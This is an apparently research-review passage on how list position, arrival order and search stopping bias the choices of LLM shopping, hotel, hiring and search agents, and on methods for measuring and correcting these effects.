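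The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives 37% to the top-left slot. Gemini's best slot is the third in the top row, with 20%, while the second gets only 8%. A seller in the second slot of the top row therefore has the best position on the page when Claude is choosing, but a poor one when Gemini is.

### What a fixed page would have got wrong

In the randomised data, the Sponsored tag slightly reduces sales. A product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time drops to 8.9% with Claude, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini. But shops often sell their best slots to advertisers. If a shop put every sponsored product in the top row, Claude's coefficients for the row and the tag would add up to 1.22 − 0.14 = 1.08, which roughly triples the odds of a sale. An analyst with only that shop's records would wrongly conclude that the tag makes Claude more likely to choose a product.

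The apparent effect of price can be misleading in the same way. Halving a product's price adds 1.12 to its utility for Claude, and moving it from the bottom row to the top adds 1.22. Claude would therefore choose a half-price product in the bottom row slightly less often than an identical full-price product directly above it in the top row. In a shop that displayed its expensive products at the top, Claude could appear to prefer high prices.

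With the slots randomised, all three models still favour cheaper, better rated and more often reviewed products. For a product with a 10% chance of being bought, the Overall Pick tag raises that chance to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. The models also concentrate their purchases on a few products and never buy some of the others, even though every product moves around the page.

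Rewriting a product's description also raised its market share on average, but the effect was less general than the largest gains suggest. In each category, GPT-4.1 rewrote one product's description, and the agents then shopped from the same shuffled pages as before. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer, but the change was not significant in three quarters of the combinations of category and model.

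### When the slot effect changes

During the study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The coefficient for the top row went from −0.07, which is barely distinguishable from zero, to +0.59, so the update created a preference for the top row where there had been almost none. The best-selling office lamp and toilet paper also changed. Position can't explain that, because the study randomised product positions with both versions.

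The final version's top-row coefficient rose from 0.34 in early August 2025 to 0.66 in late September, even though the model's name stayed the same. The coefficients for Claude and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. A correction for position effects can therefore go out of date within weeks.

Telling the agents not to let position influence them helped only a little. Claude's top-row coefficient fell from 1.25 to 1.04, so being in the top row still nearly tripled a product's odds of being chosen. Allouah and colleagues describe this drop as not significant, but it is more than three standard errors if the two runs were independent. GPT-4.1's coefficient fell from 1.08 to 0.98, which could be chance. Gemini's fell from 0.66 to 0.42.

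Adding that the customer was price sensitive reduced the position effect much more. With the ordinary prompt, putting a product in the top row affected Claude's choices as much as cutting its price by about half. With the added information, the effect matched a price cut of about 10%. For GPT-4.1, the equivalent cut fell from about half the price to 6%. Position affects fewer choices when the prompt clearly states what the buyer wants, but this can't help when the buyer has no particular wishes.

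The slot effects might have come from how the models read screenshots, so Allouah and colleagues repeated the test with the same products listed as text in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The fitted coefficients imply that Claude would pick the first slot 30% of the time and the last 4% if the products were identical, with a fairly steady decline in between. GPT-4.1 would pick the first slot 27% of the time and each of the others 8% to 13%. Gemini would pick the third slot most often, although that estimate comes from only 800 choices. None of the three curves is U-shaped. Claude favoured the first slot in the text list, but the top-left slot on the page got less than an even share of its picks, so its slot preference depends on the layout as well as the order.

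These coefficients describe choices among products that differ in many ways, and they don't carry over to easier choices. In another test, the eight products were identical except that one cost 5% less, and GPT-4.1 chose the cheaper one in 98.7% of trials. The fitted model predicts at most 39%, even with that product in the position GPT-4.1 favours most. Other differences can easily outweigh a small discount when the choice is among eight dissimilar mousepads, but here price was the only difference.

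Position still affects the choices of newer models. A later version of the ACES study covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and the effects still differ between models. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) reports 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort. Position mainly affected the final choice when effort was low, and more effort reduced the penalty for middle slots in every model that showed one. The result of a position test may therefore depend on the level of reasoning effort, which the buyer never sees.

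### Screening models before estimating their tastes

Kireyev excluded the five position-locked models, then ran a similar regression for hotels. Half of the tasks offered two hotels and half offered three.

Kireyev screened models by their first-shown rate, which is how often a model picks whichever of two reference hotels comes earlier. In tasks with three hotels, picks of the third don't count. A model that always picks the earlier hotel scores 100%, and one that always prefers the same hotel scores 50%, because each hotel comes first in one of the two orders. Kireyev excluded five models with rates outside 15% to 85%: Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The exact cutoff doesn't matter much, since the highest rate among the remaining models was 80.7% and the lowest among the excluded ones was 88.2%.

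Excluding models is still useful even though the regression has a term for the first slot, because a model that takes the first hotel 99% of the time leaves almost no choices from which to estimate its other preferences. The case for excluding the two 8B Llama models is less clear. They rarely chose a hotel outside the first slot, but when they did, they tended to choose cheaper ones, with a price coefficient of about −0.57. Qwen3 30B-A3B passed the screen with a weaker price coefficient of −0.40.

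A model can pass the screen without having preferences, because picking at random also means choosing the first hotel 50% of the time. Gemma3 1B and Phi-2 passed but hardly responded to price. When Kireyev raised the temperature to 0.7, which makes answers more random, Qwen3 0.6B's first-shown rate dropped from 98.5% to 52.2%, but its choices still barely depended on the hotels. The other four excluded models kept picking the first hotel at least 89% of the time.

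The 23 models that passed had very different preferences. On the same two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Kireyev also calculated how much more a model would pay for one extra point on the ten-point review scale, at a typical rate of $250. This ranged from $68 to $1,071 among the 20 models with reliable estimates. Even within one family, it was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for the Mini version and $500 for the Nano version. More capable models chose more consistently, but as a group they didn't favour either lower prices or higher quality.

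Every pair ran in both orders and the regression has a slot term, so a constant preference for one slot can't explain these differences. The dollar amounts are less certain. When Phi-4 Mini was prompted to reason before answering, the value of a review point fell from $1,020 to $147. The ranking of the six models in that test stayed broadly similar, correlating at 0.60 or higher with the original in every prompt format.

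Randomising the order of hotels keeps position effects from being mistaken for brand preferences, but it doesn't control for location, because each hotel keeps its location whichever slot it appears in. Some of a model's apparent preference for a chain can therefore be a preference for where its hotels are. Eleven of the 23 models preferred all five large hotel chains to a comparable independent hotel. Once Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood, only seven did, and GPT-5.4's preference for Wyndham fell from 2.17 to 1.23 on the log-odds scale.

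### The same page under another brand

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, avoided this problem by changing only the brand and product names on one target page. They wrote 24 shopping questions for the Italian market and gave four models five product pages to rank for each question. The names on the target page were either real or invented.

The five pages appeared in ten orders, with each page in each slot equally often. Every version of the target used the same ten orders, so a tendency to rank the first page highly would help all versions equally. The target's average rank was 3.21 with its real names and 3.65 with invented ones, a loss of 0.44 places (95% interval 0.23 to 0.69). About 0.14 of this came from the product name and 0.30 from the brand. The loss appeared in all four models. A strong slot effect would tend to shrink such a difference, so the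 models' underlying preference for familiar names could be larger than measured.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that a brand's popularity helps. When Monaco and colleagues put two other real brands on the target, the better-known one ranked only 0.05 places higher than the other, which was not a significant difference. The less-known brand still ranked 0.19 places above the invented one, so it seems to matter whether the model recognises the brand at all.

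Rewriting the page in three different styles, without changing its facts, improved its rank by an average of only 0.02 places. The ACES rewrites sometimes worked much better, but they changed short product titles, and the model that wrote them had information about which competitors were selling.

In a separate study, three deployed search engines did mention and cite the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The link between popularity and mentions was just as strong with web search turned off, so it can be explained without assuming that popular brands benefit from appearing higher in the search results that the models read. The popular brands may still sell better or more suitable products, which this part of the study couldn't control for.

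### Job candidates

Hiring experiments usually compare two or three short CVs. An early one, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the attraction effect. In one task, a hospital needs a nurse. Candidate A has three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and candidate B has six and three. A third candidate, the decoy, has two and five, which is worse than A in both respects but better than B in patient care. The decoy shouldn't affect the choice between A and B, but in people the attraction effect makes A more likely to be chosen.

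Position could easily confound this test, because a decoy placed at the top of the list moves A and B down. Valkanova and Yordanov therefore ran all six orders of the three candidates and averaged the results. The results varied widely between orders, but on average the decoy helped A's counterpart in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five of the six with GPT-4.

Averaging over the candidate orders makes position bias an unlikely explanation for this result. A model that always chose the first candidate would pick A in half the orders without a decoy and a third of those with one. Adding a decoy would therefore lower A's share if only position mattered, whereas the attraction effect raises it. The significance tests for GPT-4 are less convincing, because the 600 answers in each decoy condition came from only six prompts.

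Gender also had an effect that position doesn't explain. With GPT-3.5, a decoy helped a candidate more when the two were the same gender. Both models are now old, so the study is better evidence that such effects can occur than that current models have them.

David Rozado's *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025) tested gender more directly by giving 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, across 70 professions. Each model saw every pair of CVs twice, with the names swapped the second time. All the models favoured the female names overall, and most also favoured whichever candidate came first. When the labels "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" replaced the names, several models preferred Candidate A. If all the men had been Candidate A, this would have looked like a preference for men. With the genders balanced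 across the two labels, the difference between men and women disappeared.

Even a moderate position effect can reverse a gender effect. Suppose a model slightly prefers women, by 0.3 on the log-odds scale, and coming first rather than second adds 1.0. The women win 33% of the time if they always come second, so the model appears to discriminate against them, but 79% if they always come first, so it appears to favour them heavily. Sorting candidates alphabetically or by application date could unintentionally produce either result.

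Balancing the order over a whole study may not be enough if the position effect depends on how good the candidates are. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary found this pattern in *Fragile Preferences* (2025), where models compared CVs and, as a simpler test, colours. Models tended to favour the first option when all the options were good, and later ones when the options were weaker. With three options, models also showed a preference for the middle one. Position usually had a larger effect than gender, and it sometimes led a model to choose a plainly worse candidate.

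Averaging could hide such a reversal. If half the vacancies attract strong applicants and half attract weak ones, the advantage of coming first in one group could cancel the disadvantage in the other, and a regression with a single slot term would show no position effect. The reversal could also look like a gender effect. If women came first among the strong applicants and last among the weak ones, they would always have the better slot, even though each gender came first equally often overall. An experimenter can prevent this confusion by balancing the order separately for each vacancy.

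The gap in quality between candidates matters as well as their general quality. *Judging the Judges* (2025), a study of models that compare written answers, found that position bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers and only weakly on the length of the prompt. Grading answers is a different task from hiring, but the result suggests that a test with nearly equal CVs will overstate how often position determines the choice between unequal ones.

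### From short lists to long ones

All these choices involve few options: eight products, two or three hotels in the main tests, five web pages, or two or three CVs. Most of the inputs are also short, with the main exception of the product pages, which the models received as full text.

Kireyev's 300 additional tasks with five hotels give some idea of what carries over to longer lists. The tastes estimated from pairs predicted the chosen hotel 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A strong preference for the first slot also carried over. Mistral-Nemo 12B had the highest first-shown rate of the models that passed the screen, 80.7%, which corresponds to odds of about 4.2 to 1. If that advantage stays the same and the other four slots are equal, the first of five similar hotels should get 4.2/(4.2 + 4), or 51%, of the picks, compared with the 55.5% it got.

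The other models that passed the screen picked the first of the five hotels only 2% to 10% of the time. Kireyev describes their picks as spread across the slots, but an even spread would give the first slot 20%. Unless the first hotels were worse than the rest, these models were avoiding that slot. A model that picks the first option at a moderate rate in pairs may therefore still not treat five slots alike.

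If the calculation is extended to 100 similar hotels, Mistral-Nemo would pick the first one listed about 4% of the time, four times an even share. This assumes that the model reads all 100 descriptions equally well and that no other position has an advantage. The experiments with large tool catalogues give reason to doubt both assumptions.

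## Agents that search and open results one at a time

In the shopping, hotel and hiring experiments, the model had information about every candidate before it chose. A search agent instead writes a query, gets a page of titles and short extracts, opens one or two results, and then decides whether to open another, search again or answer.

A candidate's exposure is how much of its text reaches the model before the decision, which can be nothing, a title and an extract, or the full document. Exposure is the same in every slot when the whole list is in the prompt, but it tends to vary with slot in a search.

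Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, describe such searches with two actions, selecting the next unread result from a list the agent already has and spawning a new list, for instance by writing another query. *DRNOISE* (2026) adds a decision to stop, and distinguishes the records that were available from those the agent obtained and used before answering.

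### How stopping creates a position curve

Suppose an agent works down a list of 20 suppliers, reads each one perfectly, and buys from the first acceptable one. If each supplier has a 50% chance of being acceptable, slot 1 gets 50% of the orders, slot 2 gets 25% and slot 5 gets about 3%, even though the agent has no preference for any slot.

The steepness of the curve depends on how likely the other suppliers are to be acceptable. If each has an even chance, the agent opens slot 5 in only 6% of searches. If one supplier in ten were acceptable, it would open slot 5 in 66%. A regression that gives each slot a fixed bonus would therefore produce a different slot effect in each market, even though the agent follows the same rule.

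Some agents may never read beyond the first batch of results. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined logs from software that connects coding agents to outside services. When the software cut off a response that was too long, no agent asked for the rest. The logs come from a single deployment, so other agents may behave differently.

Petrova and colleagues also tested whether order matters within the first batch. Five models had to name the file behind a reported software problem, in 100 tasks where the list contained the right file. Re-sorting the list raised the share of tasks with that file in first place from 50% to about 70%, but each model's accuracy rose or fell by less than three percentage points, and none of the changes were significant. The prompt told the models to ignore order, and each task had one right answer, so the experiment didn't test preferences.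 Even when order within a batch has little effect, an agent that never asks for the second batch can't pick a file that appears only there.

### Early results change later searches

The order of results can also affect which lists the agent sees next. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026; a separate study from Xiao and Yu's) ran a public research agent on the same documents in two orders. Each pair of runs started with the same query and used the same random draws. By the fourth search, the agent had written different queries in 64% of the pairs and picked different sequences of documents in 75%.

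Xiao and Yu gave agents a question, sometimes with a wrong answer suggested by the user. GPT-5.6 Luna put the wrong name in 79% of its queries when the user had suggested it and 14% when the user hadn't. The search tool matched keywords, so queries with that name mostly returned documents about it. Evidence for the right answer appeared in the search results in 21% of trials with a suggestion and 76% without one. A name from the first search result could plausibly have the same effect, though in this study the name came from the user.

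An unproductive start can also make an agent less likely to switch to a better line of search. Xiao and Yu began some trials with a record of ten unproductive searches. Qwen3-Next then switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Seven other models also switched less often, but the difference was only 4 to 17 percentage points.

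Such early mistakes may be common on hard questions. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) found that errors in early exploration accounted for most failures on BrowseComp, a benchmark for research agents. On two other benchmarks, more of the failures came later, when the agents used tools or put together an answer.

### The same first page with two documents swapped

To isolate the effect of result order, Xiao and Yu swapped two documents on the first page, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, and kept everything else the same. For example, when the question was who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003, the right answer was Ines Ashdown and the wrong one was Maren Morrow. Each of the ten models answered up to 200 such questions twice, once with each document first.

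Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points. The effect was clear in nine models. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty answers that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The table shows five of the other nine models. Its last two columns cover only trials with the wrong document first, with the number of trials in brackets.

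| Model | Rise in wrong answers (points) | Wrong after opening the right document | Wrong without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 8 | 4% (192) | 100% (8) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 12% (175) | 100% (24) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 | 0% (58) | 43% (142) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 69% (193) | 29% (7) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66 | 66% (181) | 100% (19) |

The clearest contrast is still between Opus 5 and MiniMax M2.5. Opus 5 made errors only when it did not open the right document, while MiniMax made most of its errors after opening it. MiniMax's overall error rate rose from about 3% to 69% when the order changed.

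The extracts often showed the first name of the person in the document, so an unopened document was not always entirely unseen. The 43% for Opus 5 is also slightly too high, because the scoring counted any incorrect answer that mentioned the wrong candidate. A later check found that eight of these answers had favoured someone else, and without them the figure is 37%.

GLM-5's small effect partly reflects caution, since it declined to choose a name in 89% of trials.

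The three-action limit could explain MiniMax's errors, which look like careless reading. After one search, an agent has two actions left, enough to open one document for each name. The collection has three documents for the right name and two for the wrong one, but the agent can't open enough of them to find that out. Unless the wording favours one document, even a perfect reader faces a tie, and order may decide the answer. Haiku 4.5 opened both documents about the Stellenbrook Symposium and replied that the sources conflict, which seems reasonable.

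This also complicates the comparison with full evidence, where the order effect was within five points of zero for nine models and 7.5 points for Qwen3-Next. With all five documents in the prompt, the models, unlike the searching agents, could see the full three-to-two majority for the right answer. These models were more sensitive to order when they had to search, but the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from stopping early.

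The documents had a median length of about 18 words, while the extracts had nine, so opening a document revealed much less than opening a normal web page would. The size of the effect also depended on the interface, ranging from 23 to 46 points for GPT-5.6 Sol across the three versions of the experiment.

One of those versions inserted a document at the top of the page instead of swapping two results. As a result, in 125 of 200 questions the two conditions differed in which documents they showed as well as in the order. In the other 75, where the sets of documents were identical, the effect was smaller for nine of the ten models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 9 points, compared with 28 over all 200 questions.

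A swap like this partly tests the suggestion in *The Synthetic Web* (2026) that several failures of search agents happen because they rely too much on the top-ranked result. That study didn't test different ranks, so its results could also mean that agents believe a misleading document wherever it appears.

### The first proposal to arrive

In a market where businesses answer messages, an agent faces both the order of the search results and the order in which proposals arrive. Bansal and colleagues tested each order with three businesses.

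The three businesses in the search results differed only in position. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each one about equally often. Qwen3-4B chose the last one 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

Arrival order had a much larger effect. The models chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, picking the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. That is a 4.5-fold advantage, well below the 10- to 30-fold advantage in the paper's summary. Percentages like these could come from as few as 15 choices. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate slot effect, but the preference for the first proposal would still be too large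 to be chance.

Shuffling the search results doesn't balance arrival times, so a supplier that replies quickly can appear to be better than the others. For example, three equally good suppliers might always reply after one, two and three seconds. If the agent writes to all three at once and accepts the first proposal, the fastest supplier wins every time, even though shuffling puts each one at the top of the list in a third of the runs. A regression on list position would find no position effect and would mistake the agent's response to speed for an overwhelming preference for that supplier.

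If the agent writes to suppliers one at a time from the top of the list, their position determines who can reply first. Shuffling the list balances the order in which replies arrive, on average. But the analyst would still see a strong position effect and might wrongly conclude that the model reads the top of the list more carefully.

The experimenter can randomise the order in which proposals arrive by giving each supplier a random delay, or can hold all the proposals until the last one is ready and deliver them together in random order. If the first proposal in the batch is still chosen most often, the model favours it for its position. If the advantage disappears, the agent had been buying before it could compare proposals. Bansal and colleagues think agents take the first acceptable offer, because later proposals were so rarely chosen.

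Early acceptance might also explain why longer lists made customers worse off. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more results write to more unsuitable businesses, so they are more likely to receive a poor proposal early. They didn't test this explanation, and it fits poorly with how few businesses most models contacted.

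### A product that agents saw and didn't buy

An agent's visits to product pages help show whether a better slot affects its choice only by attracting its attention. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) sent an agent on 60 shopping trips in a simulated store, then repeated them after moving one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top.

| | Visits in 60 trips | Purchases in 60 trips |
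|---|---|---|
| Normal slot | 45 | 0 |
| Sponsored slot | 60 | 48 |

The move added only 15 visits, so even if every extra visit had led to a purchase, 33 purchases would remain unexplained. Li and colleagues conclude that prominence changes how the agent treats a product after seeing it. But the agent may also have stopped sooner and never reached the best product, in which case the move worked by reducing that product's exposure. Visits to the best product could distinguish these explanations, which visits to the inferior product can't do. The experiment also changed more than position, because the sponsored slot carried a label.

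In a store with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of trips when the store didn't try to steer it. When the store promoted other products, the model failed in all 50 trips, stopping on the first page each time. That condition also included badges, discounts and late price disclosure, so ranking may not explain all the failures. In a smaller store with about 70 products per task, changing only the ranking and recommendations cut the success rate of the same model, run with less reasoning, from 100% to 75%.

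### Correcting for what the agent left unread

A research agent can accurately summarise every document it reads and still mislead its user if most of those documents take one side. Xiao, Wang and colleagues built an audit to test for this. They score each document in a fixed pool from −1 (opposes a claim) to +1 (supports it), and use the pool's average score as the target. They then rank the same pool with either the supporting or the opposing documents first, let an agent search it, and measure how far the documents it reads differ from the target.

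The simplest estimate is the average score of the opened documents, which ranking can easily distort. Their method, CESS, starts from a prediction of every document's score, made before the search. It then uses the opened documents to correct the predictions:

estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × sum over openings of (score − prediction) / (N × p × s)

N is the number of documents in the pool, K is the maximum number of openings, p is the probability that the agent would pick this document at this point, and s is the probability that the search would last this long. Dividing by p and s is the same propensity weighting used for search clicks. It gives more weight to unlikely choices and to late openings, which the agent often doesn't reach because it stops earlier.

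In an example pool of four documents, two supporting documents score +1 and two opposing documents score −1, so the target is 0. The agent opens one document, and the prediction for each document is 0. When the supporting documents come first, the agent picks each of them with probability 0.4 and each opposing document with probability 0.1.

- If it opens a supporting document, the estimate is 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625.
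- If it opens an opposing document, the estimate is −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5.

The first result happens 80% of the time and the second 20%, so the corrected estimate averages 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is the true value. Without the correction, the average would be 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6.

The correction is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off, and −2.5 isn't a possible score. CESS therefore moves the estimate partway back towards the average prediction and limits it to the range from −1 to +1. This makes the estimates steadier but weakens the guarantee that they are right on average.

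The table shows the average error and the ranking sensitivity, which is how much an estimate changes between the two rankings. The medical test covers 200 review questions with up to four openings. The public-agent test covers 36 debatable claims and uses the first two openings.

| Estimate | Medical: error | Medical: sensitivity | Public agent: error | Public agent: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
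| Average of opened documents | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction only | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On the medical questions, CESS reduced the error by 9% and the sensitivity by 39% compared with averaging the opened documents. The unshrunk correction did worse on both measures than no correction, because four openings are too few to average out its large fluctuations.

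With the public agent, CESS reduced the error by 60%, but most of that gain came from the prediction. A prediction that ignored everything the agent read already reduced the error by 58%. Low sensitivity alone isn't a sign of success either, because a constant value has no sensitivity.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues ran a fairer test in 28 settings, comparing CESS with a simple estimate that is also pulled towards a prediction. When the two had equal error, CESS was less sensitive to ranking in 10 settings and clearly more sensitive in none. When they were equally sensitive, CESS had lower error in 3 settings and higher error in 10. The logged probabilities therefore seem to help more with stability than with accuracy.

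The method also needs the probability of drawing each document, which most agents don't provide. In these experiments, a program drew documents at random with known probabilities. If an agent always opens the top result, weighting fails, as it does for clicks on a ranking that never changes. In a simulation where the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents, the audit could give only a range for the pool's average, which by the paper's formula would cover about 1.93 of the scale's 2 points.

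### A corrected conclusion hides the effect of ranking

The difference between the corrected estimates from audits under two rankings does not measure the effect of ranking. In the four-document example, what the agent reads averages +0.6 when the supporting documents come first and −0.6 when the opposing documents come first. Ranking changed the evidence by 1.2, more than half the scale, yet both corrected estimates average 0, so their difference is 0.

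Xiao, Wang and colleagues prove the general version in one line. If an estimate has the same expected value under every search policy, its expected difference between any two policies is zero. A method that removes the influence of ranking therefore can't measure it.

Measuring that influence requires changing the search and comparing what the agent reads. Xiao, Wang and colleagues did this in 4,800 searches. They either let the agent choose documents or drew them evenly at random, and either let it choose when to stop or made it continue for ten rounds. For each question, they compared the measured effect of the agent's selection with the difference between the corrected estimates. The rank correlations were only 0.24 and 0.27 for the two models.

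The effect of stopping on a given question was harder to measure than the effect of selection. Over three repetitions, the selection effect was fairly consistent, with a reliability of about 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the reliability for stopping was about 0.10. Researchers would need many more repetitions to identify the questions where early stopping does harm.

### Controls for a search agent

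The experimenter still has to randomize the order of results in every list the agent generates, since each new query creates a new set of slots. The experimenter should first fix which documents are on each page and then shuffle them within it. Shuffling across all 88 pages of a store also changes which products appear on page 1, so it is a useful test of exposure but can't isolate the effect of slot.

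The experiment should record every result shown, which ones the agent opened, when each reply arrived and where the agent stopped. These records don't prove that opening a supplier the agent skipped would have changed its choice, because the agent may skip the suppliers it already thinks are poor.

Forced full reading provides a comparison with free search. A program opens every candidate for the agent, one at a time, and accepts no answer until the agent has received them all. The reading order should be random so that it is unrelated to list order. If the agent strongly favors the first listed candidate in free search but not after forced reading, the bias probably comes from which candidates it opened or when it stopped. If it still favors candidates near the top of the list after forced reading, it may be treating rank as a sign of quality. If it favors the candidates it read first, reading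 order itself affects the choice.

The program has to enforce the reading, because instructing a model to read more is a poor substitute. Xiao and Yu suggested a wrong answer to six models, then told them to open at least one source for each candidate they had seen. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 11 percentage points, although it opened the opposing evidence hardly more often than before. MiniMax's accuracy fell by 12.5 points, even though its rate of opening that evidence rose by about 4 percentage points. Even enforced reading may therefore not improve the answers.

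Forcing an agent to read 900 candidates in every run would be expensive. An experimenter could require this in a randomly chosen tenth of the runs and let the agent search freely in the rest.

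## Methods for removing order effects

Removing an order effect can also test whether order contributed to a preference. If an agent stops favouring supplier A once its choices no longer depend on list order, order was part of the reason it favoured A. If it still favours A, something else, such as A's description, must explain the preference. This reasoning assumes that the correction changes nothing else, which is rarely true. Many corrections also add votes, retrain the model or stop it from comparing candidates, so a fair test needs a control with the same side effect.

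Asking the model to reason before answering, telling it to ignore position, labelling fields and running tournaments can all weaken order effects, but none guarantees a result that is independent of order. Some other methods come closer to order independence.

### Shuffle, rank and aggregate

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, proposed permutation self-consistency, which has four steps:

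1. Shuffle the candidates and put them in the prompt.
2. Have the model rank them.
3. Repeat with new shuffles (20 runs in the main experiments).
4. Find the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to all the rankings collected.

That distance counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. For example, take the query "what are shrews?" and three passages. Passage M describes shrews as mole-like mammals, N describes how they find prey, and C is about cats that hunt them. The best order is M, N, C. Suppose three shuffles produce these rankings:

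- M, N, C
- N, C, M
- M, C, N

The ranking M, N, C differs from the first run's ranking on 0 pairs, from the second's on 2 and from the third's on 1, for a total of 3. The other five possible rankings have totals of 4 to 6, so the method returns M, N, C. The second run put M last, perhaps because M was in a bad slot, but M still ranks first overall because the other two runs put it first.

The original gains are now mainly of historical interest. On a task of sorting arithmetic expressions, the correlation with the correct order rose from 0.64 to 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.84 to 0.90 for GPT-4. Passage rankings usually improved too, but RankVicuna, which was trained on shuffled lists, lost 0.5 and 0.7 points on two query sets when it reranked results from a strong retriever. Twenty runs require 20 model calls, but the calls can be made at the same time, so total time rose by at most 25%.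 Five runs gave about two thirds of the benefit.

A control that aggregates 20 runs with the options in the same order, at a temperature above zero, could separate the benefit of shuffling from that of extra votes.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues also tested order effects more directly by reversing the retriever's list of 20 passages. In single runs on the 2019 web-search queries, reversal lowered GPT-3.5's nDCG@10 by 5.0 points and raised GPT-4's by 3.2. After aggregation, each model's scores from the two starting orders differed by at most 1.4 points. For GPT-3.5, aggregation added 0.5 points to the score from the retriever's order and 7.0 to the score from the reversed order.

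Aggregating choices over shuffled orders doesn't always make them stable. *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026) had a model choose among candidate database queries and measured how consistent its choice was when the starting order changed. Consistency was 19% with a single order and only 23% after eight shuffles. Shuffling within groups of candidates raised it to 29%.

### Errors that most orders share

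Aggregation can't remove an error that appears in most orders. If the model wrongly ranks passage N above passage M wherever they appear in the input, the final ranking will do the same, and the unanimous vote will make the error look reliable. Tang, Zhang and colleagues prove that their method finds the true ranking, but the proof assumes that the model misorders each pair in fewer than half of the runs.

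Taking a majority vote over more runs makes the result worse when the model ranks a pair correctly in fewer than half of orders. If the model is correct in 60% of orders, a majority of 5 runs is right 68% of the time and a majority of 21 runs is right 83% of the time. If it is correct in only 40% of orders, those figures fall to 32% and 17%.

Aggregation can also lower scores. In *Learning from Emptiness*, Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026) aggregated Qwen3-0.6B's results over ten shuffles. Its scores rose on six benchmarks and fell on four. The researchers didn't test why scores fell, but one possible cause is that shuffling discards the retriever's order.

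CapCal replaces the passages with placeholders, measures which slots the model still prefers, and subtracts that preference from the model's real choices. The correction takes one extra pass, and it raised all ten of Qwen3-0.6B's scores. However, the measured preference depends on the placeholder, so it only approximates the model's slot preference when it reads real passages. On one set of queries, eight placeholders gave scores from 38.9 to 44.8, compared with 34.2 without the correction.

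### Moving documents by attention

Attention sorting instead uses the model's position bias. In *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023) studied models that favoured the end of the input. They measured how much attention each document received as the model began its answer, moved the documents that received the most to the end, and repeated the process up to five times. *Attention Basin* (2025) similarly puts the most relevant documents in the positions that receive the most attention. Neither method makes the model less sensitive to position.

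One sort may not be enough. Suppose a distractor receives 2 units of attention in the first slot, 5 in the middle and 10 in the last, while the gold document receives three times as much as a distractor would in the same slot. If the gold document starts in the first slot, it receives 6 units, so the first sort moves it just past the middle. There it receives more than 15 units, compared with 10 for the distractor in the last slot, so the second sort moves it to the end.

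If position bias were the only obstacle, correcting for it should make one sort enough. In the example, dividing each document's attention by the usual amount for its position gives 3 for the gold document and 1 for every distractor. Peysakhovich and Lerer mentioned this idea in a footnote but doubted that such a correction would transfer between tasks.

Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested whether correcting for position bias makes a single pass of attention sorting enough. An automated research system designed and ran the study, which used two Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. The correction method estimated the usual attention at each position from documents that received little attention, then adjusted each document's attention score accordingly. Each model answered 600 questions, with about 166 documents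 in each prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One sort | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One corrected sort | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five sorts | 95.5 | 70.7 |

The correction made no difference to the first model. For YaRN, it added 8.7 points, or 37% of the gap between one sort and five. That gain may be overstated, because the study tuned the correction on the test questions.

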